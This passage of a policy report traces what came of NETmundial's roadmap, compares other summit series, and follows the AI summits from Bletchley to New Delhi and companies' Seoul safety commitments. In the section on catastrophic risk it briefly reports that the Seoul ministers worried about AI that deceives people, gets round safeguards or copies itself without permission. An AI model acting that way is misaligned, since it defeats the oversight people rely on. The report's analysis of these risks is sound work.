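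On funding, participants had asked for predictable money and a broader donor base. IGF's *Status of Donors' Contributions* (2026), which lists payments to the trust fund back to 2006, shows that both contributions and the number of donors instead fell in the first few years after São Paulo. Contributions went from $1.30 million in 2013 to $0.67 million in 2015 and $0.51 million in 2016, while the number of donors dropped from 16 to 10. The 2014 figure is unclear because the stated total is $926,203, but the payments listed under that year add up to about $1.28 million. The total apparently leaves out a US payment of $350,000 that the 2012 total includes. Contributions declined on either figure. The low point in 2016 may partly reflect timing, since a new ten-year phase of the fund began that year and contributions recovered to $1.16 million in 2017. Even so, they did not pass the 2013 level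 until 2021, without adjusting for inflation.

Several of those who had asked for stable funding could provide it themselves. CGI.br, which ran the secretariat in São Paulo, gave $100,000 in both 2013 and 2014 and is not on the list after that, though it also helped to organise the 2015 IGF in João Pessoa, and hosting is expensive. ICANN gave nothing in 2015 or 2016, then $337,451 in 2017. The United States government has given nothing since 2014. The supporters' group that promised at least $100,000 a year during NETmundial was probably the Internet Governance Forum Support Association. It gave exactly $200,000 over its first two years, about $60,000 in 2017, roughly $10,000 a year until 2022, and nothing since.

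The list shows contributions reaching $2.16 million in 2025. The IGF's accounts (2026) imply a total income of $2.52 million that year, perhaps because they also count interest and record payments at different times. Either figure is far higher than in 2013, but the funding is not much more predictable. There were only 13 donors, and two of them, Finland and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, supplied 44 per cent of the money. The foundation, a Californian charity, gave $500,000, which was its first payment to the fund.

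The IGF did better with work between meetings. Its best practice forums used the same online commenting platform as NETmundial's organisers. Brown and colleagues traced one forum's work on online abuse of women into a report by a working group of the UN Broadband Commission. At the 2015 IGF, the organisers of one main session copied NETmundial's separate microphones to collect views for the diplomats negotiating the WSIS review. Borrowing these methods required no government's agreement and few resources.

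### Surveillance after São Paulo

In the roadmap, participants asked for more dialogue on surveillance at the Human Rights Council and the IGF. According to CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2016* (2016), the Council agreed in 2015 to appoint a rapporteur on privacy in the digital age, an independent expert who investigates and reports but cannot give orders. The post came out of a campaign that Brazil and Germany had begun in the General Assembly in 2013, four months before NETmundial. The Assembly passed a second privacy resolution in 2014, and Digital Watch's *Overview of Instruments Referred to in the Agreed WSIS+10 Outcome Document* (2021) lists it among the texts that governments cited in the WSIS review. Brazil therefore got more on surveillance from the UN than from the meeting it hosted.

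No one was responsible for following up NETmundial's request that countries review their surveillance laws. Some countries did review theirs. In 2015 the US Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and in 2016 the British Parliament passed a law that put bulk interception on a firmer legal footing. Both followed Snowden's disclosures and long domestic arguments, and there is no sign that either legislature was acting on NETmundial's statement. Both countries could say they had held a review, though they reached quite different results.

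Other governments tightened their control. CircleID noted that in the week after NETmundial, Russia's parliament passed three bills on the internet and online payments, one of which regulated bloggers with 3,000 or more page views a day. Russia had refused to support the NETmundial statement, so the bills broke no promise. Turkey had a seat on the high-level committee that reviewed the final text, which included a commitment to freedom of expression, but it had blocked YouTube since 27 March.

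### The handover of internet names

The largest change people associate with NETmundial is the end of American supervision of the domain name system. The US government announced it on 14 March 2014, nearly six weeks before the meeting opened.

The supervision was based on a contract between ICANN and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Under the contract, NTIA approved changes to the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .br. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016), this was clerical work, and NTIA never refused a change. The contract mattered more as a safeguard, because the government could have taken the work away if ICANN had gone bankrupt or fallen under one party's control.

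NTIA called the handover the final phase of a privatisation that the US government had outlined in 1997. It asked ICANN to organise a plan, which had to support the multistakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure and stable, meet the needs of the service's users, and keep the internet open. NTIA also ruled out any plan that replaced it with a government or an intergovernmental organisation. So the policy and its main terms were fixed before the São Paulo meeting began.

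NETmundial could still have had an effect before it met. American officials knew that a summit prompted largely by American spying was coming in April, so they had an obvious reason to arrive with a concession. NTIA gave other reasons: ICANN had matured, and international support for the multistakeholder model was growing. The main technical organisations had also called for faster globalisation of ICANN in October 2013, just before Rousseff announced the meeting. NTIA was unlikely to mention pressure from the summit in a press release, so the omission proves little. One can reasonably claim only that the summit may have brought the announcement forward.

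ICANN set up a coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities, which asked for three separate proposals. Those on internet addresses and technical protocols were ready in January 2015, because outside bodies already handled these under agreements with ICANN. The proposal on names took longer because ICANN did that work itself, and the drafting group, with 19 members and 115 other participants, had to decide whether ICANN or a new organisation should oversee it. The group missed its January deadline. In August 2015 NTIA extended the contract by a year, and NETmundial's target of September 2015 was missed.

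ICANN's board sent the finished plan to NTIA in March 2016, and the agency approved it in June. The contract expired on 1 October. NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship of the IANA Functions* (2016) records that on 20 October the agency also ended the requirement that Verisign, which maintains the root zone file, seek permission to change it.

At NETmundial, ICANN got the sentence about structural separation weakened. Since October 2016 a separate legal entity, Public Technical Identifiers, has kept the internet's master records, but it is an affiliate of ICANN, as IANA (2016) announced. The community reached this compromise between separation and the old arrangement through two years of detailed work, in which the NETmundial wording does not seem to have mattered much. ICANN probably gained less from weakening the sentence than either side expected.

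NETmundial's participants had also wanted the discussion to reach beyond ICANN's community. That happened only in part. Anyone could join the main working groups, but the seats on the coordination group went to ICANN's constituencies and to the bodies the change directly affected.

Opponents in Congress feared that hostile governments or the UN would gain influence over the internet. They used spending bills to stop NTIA from paying for the handover, and Congress required the agency to report on every aspect of it. Although the opponents did not intend to help the handover, the reporting requirement provided better monitoring than anything NETmundial's participants had asked for.

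The handover was also expensive. It cost ICANN $32 million up to the end of 2016, including $15 million for lawyers, according to *ICANN's divorce from the US cost $32 million* (Murphy, 2017). All the donors to the IGF's trust fund together gave about $19.9 million between 2006 and 2025. ICANN had a steady income from domain name fees and a strong interest in the outcome, so it could afford almost three years of drafting and legal advice.

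### Attempts to follow up

After NETmundial, ICANN's head, Fadi Chehadé, called for a coalition to start on the roadmap "without delay". Later in 2014, ICANN, CGI.br and the World Economic Forum launched the NETmundial Initiative to advance the principles and the roadmap. The Initiative met objections over its founders' permanent seats and faded after their support expired on 30 June 2016. The anniversary meeting, NETmundial+10, adopted another non-binding statement in April 2024, on strengthening internet governance and digital policy processes.

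CircleID's 2016 account of the Initiative is much more generous about NETmundial's influence, crediting the meeting and its follow-up with building bridges and helping to avert a "cold cyberwar". As evidence, it cites calmer relations between ITU and ICANN, the IGF's renewal, progress in a UN group on cybersecurity, and an American–Chinese promise to stop stealing commercial secrets online, all from 2014 and 2015. A better mood may have helped with some of these. But NETmundial's statement does not mention commercial espionage, and these developments could equally have happened because governments had their own reasons to ease tensions.

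### Three other summit series

NETmundial is an unusual case because only other governments could deliver most of what its host wanted. Three other series of summits had different hosts and aims.

| | Global Conferences on CyberSpace, 2011–2017 | Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016 | Christchurch Call, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Growing worry about attacks on government networks and the lack of agreed rules | Fear that terrorists would obtain nuclear material | A terrorist attack broadcast live on Facebook |
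| Speed | About nine months from proposal to first meeting | About a year | Two months from attack to text |
| Text | Mostly chairs' statements | Agreed communiqués, plus promises by individual countries | A voluntary list of commitments by governments and companies |
| Follow-up body | None for the conferences; the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise from 2015 | Officials who prepared each summit; five existing bodies and a contact group from 2016 | French and New Zealand officials, then a foundation |
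| Fate | No conference since 2017; the expertise forum continues | Ended on purpose | Continues |

William Hague, then Britain's foreign secretary, proposed the first cyberspace conference in a speech in Munich in February 2011, and it opened in London that November. Budapest, Seoul, The Hague and New Delhi hosted later ones. The conferences had no secretariat, so each depended on another government volunteering to host, and none volunteered after New Delhi in November 2017. There is no count of how many of the series' promises were kept, and it would be hard to make one because the statements contained many principles but few promises that an outsider could check.

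The Dutch government used its turn as host, in The Hague in 2015, to launch a smaller project, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. Its 42 founding members included governments, companies and international organisations. The forum matches countries that need help with cybersecurity to those that can provide it. The Netherlands supported its secretariat in the early years, and the forum later became an independent foundation. It now has far more members and has helped to organise its own conferences, starting in Accra in 2023. The NETmundial Initiative had tried something similar with an online map of internet problems and solutions. By February 2016, according to CircleID, its council was considering whether the Global Forum and other existing projects could do that job more efficiently.

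In Prague in April 2009, Barack Obama called for a nuclear security summit, and 47 governments met in Washington a year later. Besides the joint communiqué, leaders brought promises about their own countries, which diplomats nicknamed "house gifts". Ukraine, for example, promised to get rid of all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit, and the last shipment left in March 2012, days before that summit opened in Seoul. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint promises, known as "gift baskets".

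The Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, two American research groups, identified 67 national commitments from the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit and found in 2012 that countries had completed about 80 per cent of them. In 2016 the White House reported that countries had completed nearly three-quarters of the more than 260 commitments from the first three summits. The White House was judging its own project, but its figure is reasonably close to the earlier one, which came from outside government.

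High completion rates are less impressive when each country writes its own promise. A government can promise something it has already budgeted for, and several probably did. The United States had also been helping other countries remove weapons-grade material since the 1990s, so some shipments would have gone ahead without a summit. The summits did give officials a deadline, and a president who had promised to remove uranium would soon have to meet the same leaders again. This seems to have had a real effect, although nobody can say how many promises were completed because of it.

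The organisers had not meant the summits to be permanent. At the last one, in Washington in 2016, governments adopted action plans for the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency, Interpol and two international partnerships against nuclear terrorism and the spread of weapons. They also set up a contact group of officials. This ending was much more orderly than that of the cyberspace conferences, but it had weaknesses. Russia, which holds one of the two largest stocks of nuclear material, had stayed away from the final summit. One of the two partnerships, co-chaired by Russia and the United States, suspended its work after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2023 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that has ranked countries' nuclear security since 2012, reported the first overall decline.

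The Christchurch Call was the fastest of the three. On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook. Exactly two months later, in Paris, Jacinda Ardern and Emmanuel Macron launched the Call with the European Commission, eight technology companies and 17 governments, including their own. Supporters promised to keep terrorist and violent extremist material off online services while respecting human rights. The United States at first declined to join but did in 2021.

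The companies had founded a joint body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, in 2017. After the Call they made it an independent organisation with its own staff, and they agreed a procedure for warning one another when an attacker's video begins to spread. The Call therefore had a practical result within months. When a gunman broadcast a racist attack in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, the streaming service Twitch ended the broadcast within two minutes of the first shots, but copies still reached millions of people through other sites. The procedure could help participating companies respond faster, but it could do little about a smaller service that reacted slowly.

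Officials from New Zealand and France ran the Call for its first five years, and in 2024 the two governments announced that a foundation would take over. No one has independently counted how many commitments its supporters have kept. A 2021 consultation relied largely on governments' and companies' reports about themselves, which are useful for learning what they tried but are much weaker evidence of what worked.

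### What helped a promise to last

The promises that people kept often had a named owner, a deadline, someone to monitor progress, and money. This is weak evidence that these features helped, because there are only four cases and sixteen possible combinations of the features. The cases are also well known partly because they left something behind, so they exclude summits that everyone has forgotten. And the features tend to occur together, because a government that badly wants a result will usually name someone to achieve it, set a date and pay for it. The owner, the date and the budget may therefore be signs of the government's determination and have little effect of their own.

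With that caution, the most important factor seems to be whether someone was clearly responsible for carrying out the promise. NTIA and ICANN were the two parties to a contract, so neither could plausibly claim that the handover was someone else's job. The Dutch government took responsibility for the expertise forum, as France and New Zealand did for the Call. In São Paulo, by contrast, participants wrote that "ensuring" stable IGF funding was essential but did not say who should ensure it.

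Deadlines helped when a mandate or contract would expire on the date. The IGF's mandate was due to run out in 2015, so the General Assembly had to act or let the forum lapse. NTIA's contract was due to expire that September, so the agency had to extend it or let it end. NTIA extended the contract, and the handover still went through a year later, which suggests that missing a deadline does little harm if somebody then has to set another. NETmundial's participants also suggested that a UN working group's proposals for improving the IGF should be in place by the end of 2015, but nobody faced any consequence if they were not. In 2016, Brown and colleagues were still recommending basic improvements to how the advisory group was chosen.

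Opponents and groups without official status can monitor whether promises are kept. Congress was hostile to the handover it monitored, and the groups that counted the nuclear promises had no formal role in the summits. But they needed promises specific enough to check. An outsider can establish whether uranium has left a country, but not whether "all the organizations" in internet governance have taken NETmundial's outcomes "into account", as participants encouraged them to do.

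The effect of money is easiest to see within NETmundial's own roadmap, where participants asked for both a longer IGF mandate and stable IGF funding. Comparing these two requests is fairer than comparing different summits, because both had the same authors, the same readers and the same lack of legal force. Governments extended the mandate by ten years, which they could do by adopting a resolution. In 2016, the first year of the new mandate, the Netherlands was the only government on the IGF trust fund's list of donors, and it gave $16,835.

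## How did the AI summits change with each host?

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, and the subject has changed each time. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union warned of "catastrophic" harm from AI at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. More than three times as many countries endorsed the declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, which does not contain the word "risk".

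### An alarm without an accident

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the first summit on 7 June 2023. In March that year, OpenAI had released GPT-4, a large step up from the model behind the original ChatGPT. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. At the end of May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

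Sunak was acting on a forecast, which came partly from the companies building the technology. Nobody had leaked secret files, and no AI system had caused a disaster. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments based the urgency on the "rapid and uncertain rate of change of AI" and on growing investment, and cited no incident. Rousseff, by contrast, had come to NETmundial after being wronged in a way that Snowden had documented.

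This made the diplomacy easier. At NETmundial, the United States was accused of wrongdoing and tried to trim the text. At Bletchley, no government had to defend its conduct, so the United States and China could both sign a strong warning without admitting wrongdoing. But because the warning was about the future, it did not require anyone to stop any particular activity.

Bletchley counts as a crisis summit only if the term covers meetings about a predicted crisis. The term fits the later meetings less well, because governments had planned each one before any new alarm. Their Bletchley statement looked forward "to meeting again in 2024", and their Seoul statement to a third gathering in France. All four summits were still ad hoc, and each depended on finding a host.

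### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Sunak's government secured a declaration 147 days after announcing the summit, 50 days faster than NETmundial's organisers. The summit aimed to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). About 150 people attended, including ministers, company heads, academics and a few campaigners. Sunak invited China despite objections within his party, and China signed the declaration. New Zealand joined it almost a year later.

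More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter to Sunak that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They objected to the agenda as well as the guest list, since people who had lost work or benefits to automated decisions had little to gain from a discussion of future models.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024. Beforehand, Sunak and the Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, published a joint article on "innovation, safety, and inclusivity", the Korea Economic Institute reports. Safety, the whole subject at Bletchley, was now one of three themes. Leaders and the heads of AI companies met by video on the first day, and ministers met on the second day. Several of the companies also made safety commitments.

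The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the signatories for each of the two days separately. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration and its annex on safety research, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement. China signed neither. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley, did not sign the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

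### Paris and New Delhi

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was much larger than Bletchley, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. France wanted to discuss jobs, culture, energy and AI for the public interest as well as safety. It also wanted to attract investment, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France.

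The final statement was on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed it. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused.

Britain and the United States objected for different reasons, at least officially. Britain's government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry.

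India hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later and organised the programme around seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), many people hoped the summit would help middle powers shape AI, so that the benefits did not go mainly to a few American and Chinese companies.

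The declaration covers each pillar briefly, and under most of them governments "take note" of a new project. The projects include a charter on spreading access to AI, a library of successful uses that other countries can copy, a network of scientific institutions and a guide to training workers. Governments did not promise money for any of these projects, and the declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

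Press reports give different numbers of endorsers for the New Delhi Declaration because countries kept joining. The count was 88 countries and organisations on 21 February and 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States, Britain and China are on it. So are Russia, Cuba and India, which had objected to NETmundial's statement.

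### Catastrophic risk in the four declarations

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency |
| United States and China | Both signed | Only the United States | Only China | Both signed |
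| Gravest harm named | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Leaders: none. Ministers: "severe risks" from weapons and from AI that evades human oversight | Harm to "information integrity" | None |
| Uses of the word "risk" | 17 | Leaders: 3. Ministers: 22 | 1 | 0 |

Word counts are more useful here, where the question is only what the texts are about, though they were a poor guide to who had influenced NETmundial.

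The Seoul ministers described AI's risks in more detail than the governments at Bletchley had, so attention to the subject did not fade steadily. They described AI that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or that could deceive people, get round safeguards or copy itself without permission. They also planned to work out, before the Paris summit, the point at which such risks would become severe. The leaders' more prominent declaration, issued the day before, had left all this out.

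The sharp break came in Paris, where governments praised Bletchley and Seoul for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers had promised to work on. In New Delhi, governments also dropped the word "safety". They recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" and said that understanding their "potential security aspects" remained important.

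The best AI systems of early 2026 could do far more than GPT-4, including much of the work of a professional programmer. The Bletchley warning had been about what more capable models might do, and those models now existed, though a government might have relaxed because three years had passed without a catastrophe.

### The hosts' interests or a change in politics?

Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* gives each summit a theme that suits its host: existential risk in Britain, innovation and security in South Korea, economic impact in France and development in India. This is a little too simple, since Britain co-hosted the South Korean summit, but there is good evidence for it.

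Britain was home to Google DeepMind and wanted to lead on safety. France had Mistral, a young company known for releasing models anyone could download. The Paris statement favoured open models and warned against market concentration, and both points suited a country whose main AI company was competing with much bigger American ones. India wanted affordable access to AI for its 1.4 billion people.

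The timing also supports this explanation. According to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, the AI governance working group they co-chaired for the Paris summit met for seven months. It must have started by about July 2024, when Joe Biden was still the American president, so France was preparing a broad summit before American policy changed. Seoul had also broadened the agenda only six months after Bletchley, when the same governments were in office in Washington and London.

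The hosts' interests do much less to explain who signed. The United States signed at Bletchley and in Seoul under Joe Biden, but refused in Paris, three weeks after Donald Trump took office. Britain, which had changed government in July 2024, also refused, and officials denied that it was following Washington. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which has less on global governance than the Paris statement and only one short section on security. If Britain really refused in Paris because of how the statement handled those two subjects, it is hard to see why the New Delhi text was acceptable.

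The differences between the two texts suggest that India learned from the refusals. The Paris statement mentioned human rights, gender equality and market concentration, and it supported a new UN panel and dialogue on AI. None of these appears in the New Delhi Declaration, which refers instead to "respecting national sovereignty" and "industry-led voluntary measures". India may have had its own reasons for each change, but together the changes removed most of what Trump's government was likely to dislike.

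On this evidence, the host largely decided what each summit was about, while the politics at the time limited what governments would sign. Neither factor fully explains why the warning about catastrophe disappeared. France had made the subject marginal before Trump returned, but it could still have kept a sentence on weapons, which might have made it easier for the British government to sign.

Most governments seem to have accepted whatever the host proposed. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Turkey also endorsed the New Delhi text. They probably did so because a voluntary text commits them to little and staying off the list would offend the host, not because they had all stopped worrying about catastrophic risk.

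### Lost focus or overdue inclusion?

AI safety researchers anticipated this problem shortly before the Paris summit. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argued that the summits should keep their core focus on the most capable systems because no other forum was dedicated to them, while the OECD, the G7 and the UN already discussed AI more generally. They warned that adding topics such as cybersecurity or false information in general could draw in many more technology companies and entangle the series in disputes like those over social media.

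Their group included people from Google DeepMind and several institutes that study advanced AI, so they had a professional interest in the subject. They were also open to including AI's benefits. But they identified the weakness fairly accurately. The summits relied heavily on the host, and later hosts might lack the early ones' expertise in AI safety.

After the Paris summit, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called it a "missed opportunity" and wanted more attention to security risks. His complaint matches how the summit text changed, though his company sells AI systems and may prefer talks about distant dangers to talks about market concentration.

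Supporters of the wider agenda answer that Bletchley left out most of the world. In remarks in Paris published by the United Nations, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that most developing countries were "left out in the cold" while a few countries and companies raced ahead. For a government whose schools lack reliable internet, the immediate danger is that its people will not get to use AI at all, and India built its summit around that concern.

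The mix of countries changed less than the totals suggest. Three of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley were African (11 per cent), compared with 12 of the 90 endorsers in New Delhi (13 per cent). Many of the additional endorsers were European countries absent from Bletchley, such as Liechtenstein and Luxembourg. The 90 countries are fewer than half of the UN's 193 members. Still, 12 African governments are better than three, and the list includes small states such as Bhutan, Fiji and the Gambia, which few people would have thought of inviting in 2023.

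It is also unclear what the newcomers gained. They could add their names to the declaration, but it commits no one to provide computing power, training or funds. Fortune described the week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment, and said that some who hoped for a real shift in global governance left with mixed feelings.

The summits could have included more countries, as supporters rightly wanted, without dropping severe risks, as critics rightly complain they did. An engineered pandemic would threaten poor countries as much as rich ones, and poor countries often have fewer hospitals to deal with it. The governments at Bletchley included a passage on helping developing countries alongside their warning, and the Seoul ministers covered "inclusivity" and severe risks in one document. New Delhi could have invited every country and kept two paragraphs on severe risks from Seoul.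 The United States might then have refused to sign, which may be the real reason New Delhi didn't keep them.

### Drafting without the public

Governments settled the AI summit texts among themselves beforehand. None of the hosts put a draft out for public comment, which NETmundial's organisers had done.

The countries at Bletchley agreed the declaration on the first of the summit's two days, so they must have negotiated it earlier, and nothing said on the second day could have altered it. Leaders at the Seoul summit met once, by video, and the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) is dated the day of that meeting, so it must also have been negotiated beforehand.

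The evidence for Paris is more direct. Three days before the summit opened, EU governments received a restricted copy of the summit statement (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). Only one sentence, in the paragraph on governance, changed afterwards. France had consulted more widely than Britain or Korea. Its governance working group included seven companies and ten civil society organisations alongside 29 states and six international organisations. More than 10,000 people also gave their priorities in an online consultation, but they were not shown a text.

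The same thing happened before the New Delhi summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), another restricted paper, went to EU officials on 10 February. Its text is almost word for word what governments endorsed. The declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected it. The wording had barely changed for more than a week, so the organisers were probably waiting for signatures.

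The AI summits have one procedural advantage in that each declaration lists the governments that accepted it. The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris, so their names are not on that list. A standing ovation doesn't show which governments agreed. India's delegate in São Paulo would have been better off with a draft some days in advance and the choice to stay off a list.

The Paris statement opens in the name of "participants" who included civil society, companies and researchers, but only governments and two regional bodies signed it. This is a bigger claim to speak for others than NETmundial's, because campaigners and companies in São Paulo could at least comment on the wording.

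Closed drafting also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a change. People outside the negotiations can't tell even roughly when negotiators dropped "catastrophic harm", or whether any government tried to keep it, whereas NETmundial's public drafts show roughly when the stronger wording on surveillance disappeared.

### Geneva, June 2027

The fifth summit will take place at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Switzerland would host it. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities, which are using AI for prosperity and progress, and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. This puts safety back on the agenda, but with no mention of frontier models or catastrophe. The organisers say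 they have kept the framework open enough to respond to new developments, so they could add severe risks if governments wanted to.

Albert Rösti, the minister whose department is leading the preparations, gave the dates of the Geneva summit in July 2026 at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he wanted the summit to address developing countries' participation and to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical uses. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to lead the work.

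The Swiss government expects to spend nearly six million francs on organising the summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That is more than three times what the IGF's trust fund spent in 2025, although the figures are not quite comparable because the IGF's host pays for its annual meeting separately. In January, the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) said that the existing budget and third-party contributions would cover the costs.

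Sponsors are to have no influence over the summit's strategy, official agenda or political results. This rule would prohibit edits like the one ICANN, a funder, won at NETmundial. But outsiders could check whether it was followed only if they could see the drafts.

Switzerland has promised more consultation than earlier hosts. A series of events called "Road to Geneva" will be open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. In April 2026 the *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), a report by the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, drew on an invitation-only discussion and 55 written submissions. Contributors wanted practical governance and tools that would stay useful after the summit. Like earlier consultations, these are about aims. Publishing a draft declaration in spring 2027, as NETmundial's organisers did before their meeting, would be a much bigger change.

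Geneva is also the seat of ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, which holds its yearly AI for Good meeting there. The 2027 AI summit will run alongside that meeting, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider argues that the summit should build on UN work such as AI for Good, UNESCO's activities and the IGF instead of duplicating it. Holding the meetings together will save delegates from small countries a second journey, but it does not give the UN any say over the summit's text.

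The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The series has hosts for two more meetings but still has no written mandate, so the Emirates, like Switzerland, will be free to choose a new subject.

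## Did governments and companies keep the promises made at the AI summits?

The four summit declarations contain little that anyone could check. The summits also led to company commitments, a network of government safety institutes and an international scientific report, which are easier to check. The report has appeared on schedule. Governments set up the institutes and the network, then renamed the network and its two best-known institutes. The companies did worst. Only six of the sixteen met their deadline in full, and some of the leading ones have since weakened their most important promise, to stop if they could not make a model safe.

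### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). The signatories included the leading American companies, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. A safety framework sets out how a company will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them.

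In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), companies promised to assess risks before releasing a model, set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and explain how they had chosen them. There had to be a way to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. The companies also promised to give public reasons for any change in their approach.

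Unlike most of NETmundial's roadmap, these promises specified who would act and by when. But the text did not make anyone responsible for collecting the frameworks or judging whether they were good enough.

### Counting the frameworks

The Midas Project (2025), a small American watchdog, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker nine days after the deadline. It checked whether each company had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment, and it gave letter grades for quality. Ten of the sixteen companies had fallen short, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) divides the tracker's results into six companies that met the commitments in full, four that met them in part, and six that did not meet them.

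A framework could meet every component without being good. The Midas Project, a campaigning organisation, gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The grades are one organisation's opinion, but the criticism of the thresholds matters because the companies had promised thresholds that could be tested.

The number of frameworks has grown since, mostly because other companies joined. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, covers twenty signatories, twelve of which have published a framework. Ten of those twelve were among the original sixteen signatories. Of the other six original signatories, IBM summarised its existing practices, Samsung published a framework for AI on its devices, and Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had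 published nothing.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed later assessment. It scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent.

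These scores overstate how far companies broke their promises, because nobody in Seoul had promised to match the nuclear industry. They also depend on the method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while another rating, which covered more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind four times Meta's score. The Stelling team's organisation, SaferAI, had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Still, some of the team's findings are relevant to the Seoul text. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development.

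Not all of the frameworks include the promise to stop. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only six companies appear on both of METR's lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

### Would the companies have written them anyway?

Some companies would have published safety policies without the Seoul summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before they signed in Seoul. Those policies cannot be credited to the summit, although Google DeepMind published its policy only four days before the meeting opened and may have had the date in mind.

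The summit is most likely to have made a difference to the other seven original signatories with a framework. Their frameworks are also weaker, with a median of 18 per cent on Stelling and colleagues' scores, against 33 per cent for the three companies that had started earlier. Perhaps companies that write a framework to meet a deadline write a less thorough one, or perhaps the early three had more staff working on safety. The summit probably led to several frameworks that would not otherwise have existed by 2025, but most of them do not commit the companies to very much.

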